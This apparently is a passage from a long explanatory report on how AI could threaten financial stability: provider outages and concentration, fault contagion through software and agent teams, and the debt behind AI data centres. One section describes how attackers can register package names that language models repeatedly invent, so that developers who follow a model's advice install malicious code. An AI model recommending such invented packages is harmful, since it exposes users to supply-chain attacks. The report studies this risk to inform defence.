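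The figure of 13 minutes also depends on the bank switching instantly. Suppose its main provider's 44 hours of downtime come as 22 outages of two hours each. If the bank takes half an hour to switch each time, it is without a model for about 11 hours a year, and a faster switch would avoid most of that time.

Average uptime figures can hide long interruptions. Fable 5's suspension lasted about as long as the total downtime, over ten years, of a service with 99.5% uptime. A bank that estimates its risk only from the provider's past technical faults would leave out government orders and contract disputes, which may cause the longest interruptions. Some customers can also lose access while the provider's systems are running. OpenAI once reported on its status page that a fault had wrongly suspended some users' accounts.

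### How many firms rely on the same providers

In its 2024 survey, the Bank of England asked British financial firms to name their top three outside suppliers of cloud services, AI models and data. The three most common model providers made up 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022. For data suppliers, the share rose from 25% to 33%. For cloud providers it was 73%, somewhat lower than in 2022, but the 2026 survey put the share for cloud and computing suppliers at 79%.

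The 44% is the top three model providers' share of the names on firms' lists, not of firms' AI use, so it doesn't show how many firms would be affected if one of the three failed. If every firm listed three providers, the average firm would have named about 1.3 of the top three (3 × 0.44). That could mean that every firm used at least one of them, or that 44% of firms used all three and the rest used none. The 44% also covers many kinds of AI. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up only 17% of the uses firms reported.

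Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) indicates how many firms one provider's failure could affect. In its worldwide survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used about 1.8 of the four, and many firms already have a second provider. But a firm that uses one for programming and another for customer service may not have tested either as a replacement for the other.

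Some regulators would lose the same tools as the firms they supervise, since 48% of the regulators surveyed used OpenAI's models. The report also found that the top three cloud companies served more than 80% of the financial firms. Many firms may therefore be closer to the nine-hour example than the 13-minute one, although firms that use the same cloud company don't necessarily depend on the same data centre.

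### How an outage could become a financial crisis

Losing payments for a day would harm financial firms much more than losing meeting summaries. In a 2026 speech on resilience, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described how an operational failure can spread. An outage that disrupts payments can leave a firm unable to deliver collateral, the assets it pledges as security for what it owes. Customers who hear about the problem may then withdraw their money, leaving the firm less able to cope with the next shock.

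Suppose an investment fund owes a bank £500 million of extra collateral by 4 p.m. The fund has the money, but the AI agent that prepares its transfers stops working at 3 p.m. The bank can't tell whether the fund lacks the money or just can't send it. If the bank assumes the fund lacks the money and sells the fund's assets, other holders of those assets suffer losses, even though nobody was short of money when the outage began.

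The length and timing of an outage matter more than total downtime. British firms must be able to make critical payments on the intended day even during a severe disruption. A single outage in the last hour before a deadline could make a firm break this rule, while nine hours of downtime spread over many short outages might never do so.

In 2026, the Bank is testing a global disruption to a cloud company in both of its regular exercises for the sector. In one, about 40 of the most important firms work through the scenario together. In the other, a desk-based test, firms report how they would respond, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. If many firms name the same fallback, the exercises could reveal a weakness that no firm could see alone. A desk-based test is less useful for finding out whether the fallback would have enough capacity for all of them.

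### Would everyone's second choice have room?

Suppose several providers of equal size each use a share u of their computing capacity. If one of n providers fails and all its customers move to the others, each survivor's load rises to:

u × n / (n − 1)

If one of n equally sized providers fails and its work is spread evenly over the others, they can absorb it only if each was using no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity. That limit is 90% with ten providers, 67% with three and 50% with two. A concentrated market therefore needs much more idle capacity, which is expensive, and no provider has much reason to pay for it on its rivals' behalf.

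An outage is worse if it hits the largest provider. If that provider handles half of all requests and its rivals run at 80% of capacity, they have room for only a quarter of its requests. Service may then slow down or fail for the rivals' existing customers, even though they never used the provider that failed. Software can make the overload worse, because many programs repeat a request when they get no answer. If a provider can't serve 40 of every 100 requests, it may receive those 40 again a few seconds later, together with the next 100.

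The events of 2026 didn't really test whether rivals could take on a provider's customers. Fable 5 was new and Anthropic's older models stayed available, while Cursor's developers never had to move. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that, after OpenAI announced its plan to leave, Anthropic said it would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. A rival may be able to make room for new customers with eleven weeks' notice, but in a sudden outage it would have to manage with the machines it already had running.

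A bank can pay a second provider to reserve capacity, and can regularly send that provider some real work so that staff know the switch works. This also lets the bank look for the second model's errors before it has to rely on it. A bank that switches to an untested model during an outage restores its service quickly, but may not discover for months that the new model has been making worse decisions. If most firms move to the same provider, they will share its errors until the outage ends.

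Firms can fall back on people only if they still employ enough of them. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, of which a language model handles 800 and staff handle 200. After a two-day outage, 1,600 claims are waiting. If the insurer can then process 1,100 a day while 1,000 new ones arrive, it needs 16 days to catch up. Insurers usually do little to help one another's customers in such cases, and if they all used the same model, none would have staff to spare.

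### Would separate in-house systems be safer?

If firms ran models on their own machines, each would probably have more outages, but fewer firms would be down at once. Suppose a hundred banks share a provider that is available 99.5% of the time. All hundred lose their model together for about 44 hours a year. If each bank instead runs its own system, and these systems are available 98% of the time and fail independently, the average bank is without a model for about seven days a year, but ten or more banks are down at once for only about 18 minutes a year.

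Each bank would prefer the shared provider, because it cuts the bank's own downtime by three-quarters. The financial system might be better off with the less reliable separate systems, since customers and other banks could usually work around a few failures. As with the shared hiring algorithm that Kleinberg and Raghavan studied, each firm's best choice may not be best for the firms as a group.

Running separate copies of a model protects banks from failing together only to the extent that their systems are independent. A hundred banks could each run a copy of the same downloaded model in the same cloud company's data centres, and install the same faulty update on the same night. Each bank would also need enough skilled staff to keep its system secure, which would be hard for small banks. If many of them fell behind on security fixes, one attack could disable them all.

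A firm with its own copy of a model is better protected against losing access. After May, Snowflake's customers could no longer use OSS 120B on its platform, but a firm that had downloaded the model could keep running it. A downloaded copy would also keep working if the provider went out of business, although a government could still forbid firms to use it.

A bank could rent the best model for ordinary work and keep a simpler one on its own machines for tasks that can't wait. In the 2024 survey, firms rated only 12% of their uses of foundation models as highly material to their business, so the in-house system might not need to be very large. But that share could grow quickly if firms let agents make payments.

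## How faults spread through software and chains of agents

A bank that runs a language model on its own machines still depends on software that other people wrote. The model needs a library (a collection of ready-made code) to run, that library needs other libraries, and the bank's own programs act on the model's answers. A fault in one of these components may stay there or spread to others. How far it spreads depends mostly on how many other components each faulty one affects.

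### The threshold for contagion

Let R be the average number of components to which a faulty component passes its fault. One fault then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. The total follows the same formula as the falling share index did:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This holds when R is below 1. When R is above 1, each round of faults is larger on average than the last, and the spread can continue until no sound components are left to reach.

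R is the average number of components that pick up a fault directly from one faulty component. If each component connects to four others, and each of those has a 20% chance of picking up the fault, R is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and a single fault eventually reaches five components on average, counting the first. If the chance is 30%, R is 1.2, and the average total is 32 components after ten rounds of spread and 225 after twenty.

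Individual faults can differ a lot from these averages. When R is 0.8, 41% of faults never leave the component where they started. When R is 1.2, about 60% of faults still die out by luck, and the chance that three in a row die out is about one in five. A company that has seen three faults die out therefore can't conclude that its systems are below the threshold.

The formula also assumes that every connection leads to a component that is still sound. In real software, many connections lead back to the same few components, so the spread slows earlier than the formula implies.

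### What raises and lowers R

Shared libraries raise R by adding connections. If 40 programs use a library and each has a 3% chance of picking up a fault from it, R is 1.2 at that step. Wide permissions raise the chance that a fault spreads through each connection. An agent that misunderstands its task can corrupt the payroll system if it has administrator rights, but not if it can only read customer records.

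R also depends on how long a fault lasts. If a faulty component has a 5% chance each day of affecting each of its four neighbours, R is about 0.74 when engineers repair it after four days and about 1.2 when they take a week. Automatic updates can install a faulty version everywhere before anyone has noticed the fault, but they also deliver the repair quickly.

Small improvements matter most near the threshold. If R is 1.2 and a company adds tests that catch half of the faults passing between components, R falls to 0.6 and the average fault stops after affecting 2.5 components.

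Some failures reach many machines without contagion. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, each of which had received the update directly rather than from another computer. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats a bad update, or a library that someone has tampered with, as a common shock of this kind. In the paper's model, dividing agents into separate groups can limit contagion but doesn't remove the losses that come from sharing a model. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they can't show how close any real system is to the threshold.

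Nagaraj and Lee also point out that agents can affect one another through technical connections and persuasion. Suppose a company cuts every technical connection between its agents but still lets them read one another's messages. If each misled agent convinces 1.2 others on average, the error can keep spreading.

### Code that models write

Language models now write much of the code in which such faults could start. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, and Google has reported a share of 75% for its new code. Both figures come from companies that sell coding models, and neither measures how carefully people checked the code.

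Programs that have no library in common can still contain the same mistake if one model wrote code for all of them. If twenty banks ask a model for code that works out when a payment is due, and the model omits a regional holiday, all twenty programs will fail on the same day. An engineer who lists the banks' shared libraries won't find the connection, because each bank has its own copy of the mistake.

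Researchers have measured this kind of repetition best for invented package names. A package is ready-made code that developers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist.

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package didn't exist. They invented 205,474 different names in total. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models 21.7%.

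An invented package name is usually harmless at first, because the installation fails and the developer notices. But anyone can upload to these registries, and if an attacker registers the name, the next developer who follows the model's advice will install the attacker's code.

Attackers would have little reason to publish malicious packages under names that models invent if the names were different every time. To test whether the names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. When a name recurs reliably, many developers can receive it independently, and one malicious package could reach all of them.

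An early test suggested that people do install such packages. Willison reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated scanners and repeat installations add to download counts, so the number of developers who followed a model's advice may be far lower.

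### Have newer models stopped inventing packages?

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. These models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The best model of 2024 invented 3.59%, so the leading models had barely improved on this measure in two years. However, the open model in the new group did as well as the commercial ones.

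Smaller models still invent software packages much more often than larger ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and found that all eight invented packages. Within the same model family, the difference between smaller and larger versions was 16 to 21 percentage points.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in his data, but they account for 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). This helps explain why Spracklen and colleagues could find that 81% of invented names came from only one model. Most invented names are rare, but a few common ones cause a large share of the errors, and switching to another provider's model doesn't avoid them. Attackers can't register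 some of the 104, because the registries reserve or block those names.

Churilov also accidentally tested whether attackers use such lists. He had meant to keep the names private, but his list was public for six months. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on it and 24 of the 2,178 other names, about 1% of each group. The groups are small, so the study would probably have missed an increase of less than tenfold. Researchers also register names to protect them, and Churilov did not inspect most of the packages. At least one of the 25 contained malicious code. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malicious packages.

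These results come from a single independent researcher. Earlier versions of the paper counted some correct code as errors, and the corrected rates are about a fifth lower. The models also answered without looking anything up. A coding agent that checks the registry before it recommends a package should invent far fewer names, though the check won't help once an attacker has registered an invented name.

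How far a malicious package spreads then depends on what other people build on it. Spracklen and colleagues mention an attack on PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. For five days in December 2022, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux could receive malicious code along with it. The stable version, which most companies use, was not affected. The same malicious code distributed with the stable version would have had many more connections to spread through.

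### How errors grow in a team of agents

Agents that pass work to each other can spread errors in ordinary language as well as in code. One agent might misread a contract, a second might use the misreading to calculate a payment, and a third might approve the payment because the arithmetic is correct.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Each arrangement had the same overall computing budget.

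| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error growth in the record of their work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Separately; a final step joins their answers without checking them | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | They debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator checks, and the agents also talk to one another | 5.1 | 45.2% |

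The figure of 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, based on the text they produced while working. It doesn't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. They failed on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for single agents, which is 1.18 times as often.

The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. If n agents each do one part of a task, each has a chance p of getting it wrong, and one mistake ruins the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three agents and p = 10%, that is 27%, or 2.7 times one agent's failure rate. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a general limit for such a team of n times one agent's failure rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues never used more than nine agents, so the ratio could not have exceeded nine.

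Their measure of error growth was also a poor predictor of success. It had no statistically significant effect once they controlled for other differences between the arrangements, such as how much effort went into messages.

The kind of task mattered much more. In financial analysis, agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately, and a centralised team solved 63.1% of the tasks compared with 34.9% for a single agent. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the single agent solved 56.8% and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the object, while a team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, then use up its budget discussing their findings.

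Checking did reduce mistakes. Teams that debated or had a coordinator made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, whereas independent teams made 4.6% more. However, a coordinator can catch only the errors it recognises, and it may miss the same ones as the other agents. Mixing models was not an easy remedy in a small test on web research, where centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

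### When a false claim enters the conversation

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* measured errors that arose during the work. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead introduced one false claim and tracked which agents adopted it. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

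Their model has a threshold like the one for faulty components. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim has a chance β (beta) of convincing each agent that reads its messages. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it again with probability δ (delta). While few agents believe the claim, it gains ground if:

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ (rho) measures how densely the agents are connected. It is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing which agents read which others' messages. If every agent reads four others' messages, ρ is 4. It is also 4 if one coordinator exchanges messages with 16 workers. The average agent then has fewer than two connections, so the average would understate the danger of a hub. Dividing β × ρ by δ gives a version of R, because it multiplies the number of agents convinced per round by the number of rounds an agent typically believes the claim.

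Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by fitting the model to the spread they observed:

| Arrangement | Chance of convincing a reader (β) | Chance of dropping the claim (δ) | Share of agents with the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Layers, each passing work to the next | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Layers whose members also talk to one another | 85% | 2% | 82% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

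Agents that were all connected to one another were the hardest to convince with a single message, but they received so many messages that nearly all of them adopted the claim. If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4, so β × ρ is 1.48, about 60 times δ. Even if the agents were much more sceptical, β × ρ would be far above the threshold, because agents hardly ever dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

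Errors can be dangerous even below the threshold. In a chain where messages travel only one way, ρ is zero, so the model never predicts growth. But a mistake by the first agent can still reach the last one, whose answer may be the only one anybody uses.

These experiments also can't show how often false claims enter real systems. Agents may drop an error more easily if something contradicts it, such as a program that crashes or a bank balance that doesn't add up. A plausible misreading of a contract may go unchallenged until the other party complains.

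The hub did worst in this experiment, while centralised teams had the least error growth in the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues. Both results can be right, because a coordinator that checks its workers' answers can stop a worker's mistake, but if it accepts something false, it passes it on to all the workers. A company that gives its agents a coordinator reduces the risk from many small errors but becomes more vulnerable to a single error by the coordinator.

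### Predicting how far an error will travel

Before a company deploys a team of agents, it would like to know how an error would affect their final answer. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this by measuring how each agent responds to errors in what it reads.

Suppose a research agent makes an error of size 1. An analyst who reads its notes corrects half of the error, and a writer repeats the rest unchanged, so the final report contains an error of size 0.5. If the writer also reads the research notes directly and picks up another 0.4 from them, the total is 0.9. The method multiplies the agents' responses along each path and adds up the paths. This gives a sum like 1 + R + R² + … that stops after the last agent, so the total stays finite even if every agent makes the error worse.

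Yu and colleagues tested the method on three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six arrangements, including chains, debates and votes. They ran each question once normally and once with an error added, then compared the agents' messages. The method's ranking of situations by vulnerability correlated at 0.84 with the observed ranking. A simpler statistical method, which predicted the outcome directly, reached 0.47.

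The method also helped the researchers decide where to intervene. When they gave retrieved evidence to the agent it picked, the team of agents was 19 percentage points more accurate on average than with no retrieved evidence, and used 16% more text. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent, because the evidence might have helped whichever agent received it.

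A company can use a good ranking to pick the safer of two designs, but the ranking doesn't show whether either is safe enough. The study's vulnerability scores measure how much an error changes the content of the answer, not how often the task fails. Language models did the scoring, and although the researchers compared them with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, all of these models could overlook the same mistakes. The questions came from areas such as encyclopedia articles and basic science, and the agents didn't have to make payments or change programs.

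### Models that find faults, and the risk of repairing them

The strongest reason to doubt that AI will make software more fragile is that models also find and repair faults, both in code written by people and in code written by models. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* gives examples. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its usual number. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported 26 vulnerabilities in its products in May, most of them found by AI models, compared with fewer than five in a normal month. Some of the flaws that models found had been in widely used software for years.

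Each flaw that a developer repairs before it causes trouble leaves one fewer fault to spread, and faster repairs reduce R. If models come to find faults faster than they add them, software could become safer even as models write more of it. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, because a count of repaired bugs doesn't include the new ones.

Finding a flaw is also only the first step in fixing it. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, but it had reported only 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the software's maintainers. Somebody has to check that each flaw is real, write a repair, test it and install it without breaking anything else. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who couldn't keep up with twenty times as many reports.

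Attackers can use the same models, and they need only one unrepaired flaw. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, GPT-5.5 solved a difficult software analysis problem in under 11 minutes, while a human expert needed about 12 hours. The institute's tests suggest that firms will have less time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack. They don't show that models can reliably break into a well-protected bank, because they didn't include people actively defending a system.

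The Bank of England expects frequent patching to cause some outages even in the best of the three scenarios it considered, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers. Firms might also come to depend on a few AI providers for finding and repairing flaws. If one of those providers went down during a wave of attacks, many firms would lose part of their defence.

A rough calculation shows why firms might reasonably skip some testing. Suppose a bank can test a patch for a week, which cuts the chance that the patch causes an outage from 0.5% to 0.1%, and that an attack and an outage would do equal damage. If attackers have a 0.02% chance of exploiting the flaw each day, waiting a week adds about 0.14 percentage points to the risk of an attack and takes 0.4 off the risk of an outage, so the bank should wait. If AI raises the daily chance of an attack to 0.1%, waiting adds about 0.7 points, and the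 bank should install the patch at once.

Every other bank that uses the software faces the same choice. When attacks are slow, some banks install a patch early and the others learn from any problems it causes. Fast attacks lead all of them to install it on the first day, so if the patch is faulty, no bank is still running the old version.

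## How a fall in AI companies' value would reach lenders and users

A provider can also stop a service because it has run out of money. Language models run in data centres that can cost billions of dollars each, and AI companies pay for many of these with money from investors who expect profits years from now. If investors start to expect less, they may stop providing money even while customers keep using the models.

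### How much the largest companies owe

Five American companies that investors call hyperscalers, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, do much of the building. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England estimated that they would issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, as Milliken and Seers reported. This is more than twice last year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (2026). The Bank's wider count put AI-related borrowing worldwide at about $450 billion, according to Dünya's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*.

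Bonds are only part of what the hyperscalers have promised to pay. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that their debt and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion. Suppose a hyperscaler wants a $10 billion data centre but doesn't want to borrow. A separate company can borrow the money and build it, and the hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease. The loan is the other company's debt, but the hyperscaler still has to pay the rent, and it may also have guaranteed the loan.

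The $4 trillion comes due over time, and the hyperscalers would owe some of it only if another company failed to pay. That condition also makes it hard for a lender to judge how much a hyperscaler could owe in a bad year.

### From lower expectations to an unpaid loan

Small changes in expectations can move share prices a lot. If a company will pay its shareholders a profit of P next year, the profit grows at a rate g for ever, and investors require a return of r, the company is worth:

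Value = P / (r − g)

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion next year, forecast that its profit will grow 5% a year indefinitely, and require an 8% return. The company is then worth about $333 billion. If they lower their growth forecast to 4%, its value falls by a quarter, to $250 billion, although next year's expected profit hasn't changed. Raising the required return to 9% while keeping the 5% growth forecast has the same effect, so AI shares can also fall just because interest rates rise.

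A lower share price doesn't reduce an AI company's cash, but it becomes a problem when the company or one of its suppliers needs to raise money. Suppose a data-centre company has borrowed $8 billion at 6%, and rent from an AI provider leaves it $700 million a year after costs. It can pay the $480 million in annual interest. If it has to renew the loan at 9.5%, the interest rises to $760 million and it can no longer pay, even though the AI provider has never missed a rent payment.

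The lender could take over the data centre and look for another tenant, but it may find few if many providers are cutting back. The building may also be outdated. In July, the Bank of England noted that AI debt has tended to run for more than ten years, while a data centre can age quickly if it can't support the latest chips.

Many of these lenders are investment funds rather than banks. The Bank cites an OECD estimate that the share of such "private credit" financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Banks lend to these funds, so the funds' losses could reach banks too. The ECB doesn't consider banks materially exposed to a fall in AI-related assets, but it warns of spillovers through their strong links with other financial firms.

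Lenders are already showing small signs of caution. Bloomberg reported that the Bank found some private credit funds have become choosier about data-centre deals, and that trouble at one firm can affect the terms for similar projects.

### When a supplier funds its own customer

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a company that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI provider, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, and values its stake in the provider at $10 billion. But nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet. The chipmaker has only got its own money back, and it has $3 billion less cash than before because it paid to make the chips.

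This can work out well, as it can when carmakers lend to people who buy their cars. If the provider's customers pay enough for its services, the chipmaker made a good investment. But if the provider fails, the chipmaker has to write off its $10 billion stake and loses next year's orders. Investors who treated the $7 billion as a profit that would recur every year will mark down the chipmaker's shares.

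*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the IMF's review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Even if the AI companies spent all $950 billion on keeping those promises, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors.

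The deals also make it harder to tell how much demand there is for AI. A chipmaker's sales are normally good evidence that customers want its chips enough to pay for them, but they are weaker evidence if the chipmaker supplied the buyer's money.

### Does revenue growth justify the spending?

Optimists can point to AI companies' profits and to the demand for chips. TVN24's *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"* quoted the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, in December 2025 as saying that AI companies, unlike those of the dot-com bubble, have positive cash flows and aren't built on hope alone. He added that this didn't mean they would all win. In the first half of 2026, AI companies kept reporting good earnings, and chips were so scarce that customers still wanted older ones.

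How long chips stay useful matters almost as much as revenue. To earn an 8% return, every $100 of equipment has to bring in about $25 a year after running costs if it lasts five years, but only about $17 if it lasts eight. Analysts now expect the hyperscalers to invest more than $1 trillion in 2028. If all of that went into equipment that lasted five years, it would have to bring in about $250 billion a year after running costs. The actual figure would be somewhat lower because some of the money will go into buildings, which last longer than chips, but spending in 2029 would raise the total needed.

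Much of the spending could therefore pay off if revenue keeps growing quickly and older chips stay in demand, but shares could still be too expensive. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value while the number of internet users kept growing. Many people who had correctly predicted that the internet would change the economy still lost money.

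Most hyperscalers have high credit ratings and large businesses besides AI, which would help them withstand a fall in AI companies' value. Their free cash flow, the cash left after investment, is shrinking, but a provider or data-centre company with no other business would run short of cash much sooner.

### What a crash might do to the British economy

In the July report, Bank of England staff worked through a hypothetical crash in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had thought. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time. UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points as a result. Higher borrowing costs account for about half of this fall and lower share prices for about 36%.

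That would be a serious recession for many households and companies, but British banks had already passed stress tests covering economic damage of this size. In November the Bank set out plans to lower their capital requirements by 0.3 percentage points.

The scenario isn't a forecast, and the staff gave no probability for it. Its result assumes that the American and British government bond markets keep working well. Investors usually buy government bonds when shares fall. After a fall in AI shares, they might have a reason to sell both, because many expect growth from AI to help governments manage their debts. The staff acknowledge that the damage could have been worse if the bond markets had come under pressure.

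None of the assumed shocks involves a provider closing a service, so the estimate covers a fall in the value of AI companies but not the cost to a bank or hospital that loses access to its model at the same time.

### The falls of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq fell 18% between its record high on 6 October and 20 November, a loss of about $8.7 trillion, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year*. Almost half of that loss came in the last week. The S&P 500 was more than 10% below its peak. Investors worried about returns on AI spending, about whether newly elected governors would slow the building of data centres, and about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, whose chief executive had resigned.

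Some of the losses reversed within days. The Bank of England's report, published on 26 November, put the fall in major share indices at around 4–6% over three months, Milliken and Seers reported. That figure looks much milder than CNN's partly because it doesn't start from the peak.

The Bank thought hedge funds had amplified the swings by cutting their borrowing. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $300 million to hold $400 million of AI shares. A 10% fall costs it $40 million, which leaves $60 million of its own money. If its lenders let it hold shares worth no more than four times its own money, its limit is now $240 million. It has to sell a third of its remaining $360 million of shares, even if its managers expect the price to recover.

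Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader* reports that hedge funds' equity positions and loans for buying shares rose from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP between 2024 and 2026. In July, the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI investments and had to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral.

Yet the damage stayed mostly within the stock market. On 10 November, Breeden called the selling orderly and said the repricing of AI companies' shares and debt wasn't necessarily something to worry about, according to Sina's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026). The worst week came after she spoke, but the Bank still considered spillovers limited after that week.

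American government bonds probably helped. Investors bought them on 20 November and their prices rose sharply, so funds that needed cash could sell them without adding to their losses. AI debt was also a small part of the bond market at the end of 2025, when the hyperscalers accounted for only 3% of outstanding American bonds with good credit ratings.

The sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn was therefore a reasonable test of whether markets could absorb one, but a poor test of the later steps, because it lasted only weeks and no large AI borrower seems to have missed a payment. If a fall were as deep and long as the one in the July scenario, more companies would have to renew their loans while it lasted.

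### Why the IMF has become more worried

In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, argued that a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system, because companies were paying for the boom mainly with equity rather than loans. When a share loses value, its owner is poorer but hasn't defaulted on a debt, whereas a borrower who can't repay passes the loss to a lender, who may have debts too.

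A year later, the IMF named an AI-driven fall in markets as one of the three main risks to financial stability. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the hyperscalers' share of new bonds with good credit ratings had grown from less than 1% in 2024 to 10%. The Bank of England's 8% is a different measure, but both show how quickly debt has replaced equity and cash. The IMF also saw growing evidence that AI may need less investment than companies planned, or bring smaller economic gains.

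The wider economy has also come to depend on data centre construction. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reported that the IMF expects global growth of 3.1% this year and credits AI investment with offsetting part of the drag from the war in the Middle East. If companies stopped building data centres, construction firms and chip factories would lose orders even if banks lost no money.

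The IMF thinks a fall in AI companies' value, rising government bond yields and cyberattacks might each be manageable alone, but it is concerned that any of them could expose weaknesses such as heavy borrowing. This warning is about how badly a fall could spread, and it gives little indication of how likely the fall is.

### Losing an investment and losing a service

Anthropic's shares fell by 8.5% on 20 November, soon after the company went public, but a lower share price doesn't stop Claude from working. Investors can lose money for reasons that help users. The ECB lists competition from cheaper AI models as a possible trigger for a fall, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). That competition could save money for a bank that rents a model while hurting the owners of an expensive data centre.

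A fall in a provider's value hurts users more if the provider has been charging them less than its services cost. Once investors stop covering the difference, the provider has to raise prices, limit use or drop its least profitable models. Businesses that use agents are especially exposed because an agent may use much more computing power per task than a chatbot. If an agent handles an insurance claim for $4 and an employee does it for $10, tripling the agent's price to $12 makes the employee cheaper, but the insurer may no longer have that employee.

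### Would a failed provider's models keep running?

Suppose a provider has $10 billion a year in revenue. It spends $7 billion on running its models, $6 billion on training new ones and $2 billion on interest, so it loses $5 billion. If it goes bankrupt, a new owner could buy the models without the debt, stop training and make $3 billion a year. The lenders and shareholders would lose heavily, but customers might notice only that no new models appeared.

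If running the models costs $12 billion, however, they lose money even before debt and training costs. A buyer would have to raise prices, cut costs or close the service. Whether a failed provider's models stay in service therefore depends largely on whether customers pay more than the models cost to run, which outsiders often don't know.

Transferring a failed AI provider's service to a buyer could also go wrong. A buyer can copy the trained model's files, but running the model takes many chips, which the provider may rent from a cloud company it hasn't paid. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, if it can pay its current bills. A cloud company that already owns part of the provider would be an obvious buyer. It could keep the service going, but the provider's customers would then depend on it for both the model and the computers.

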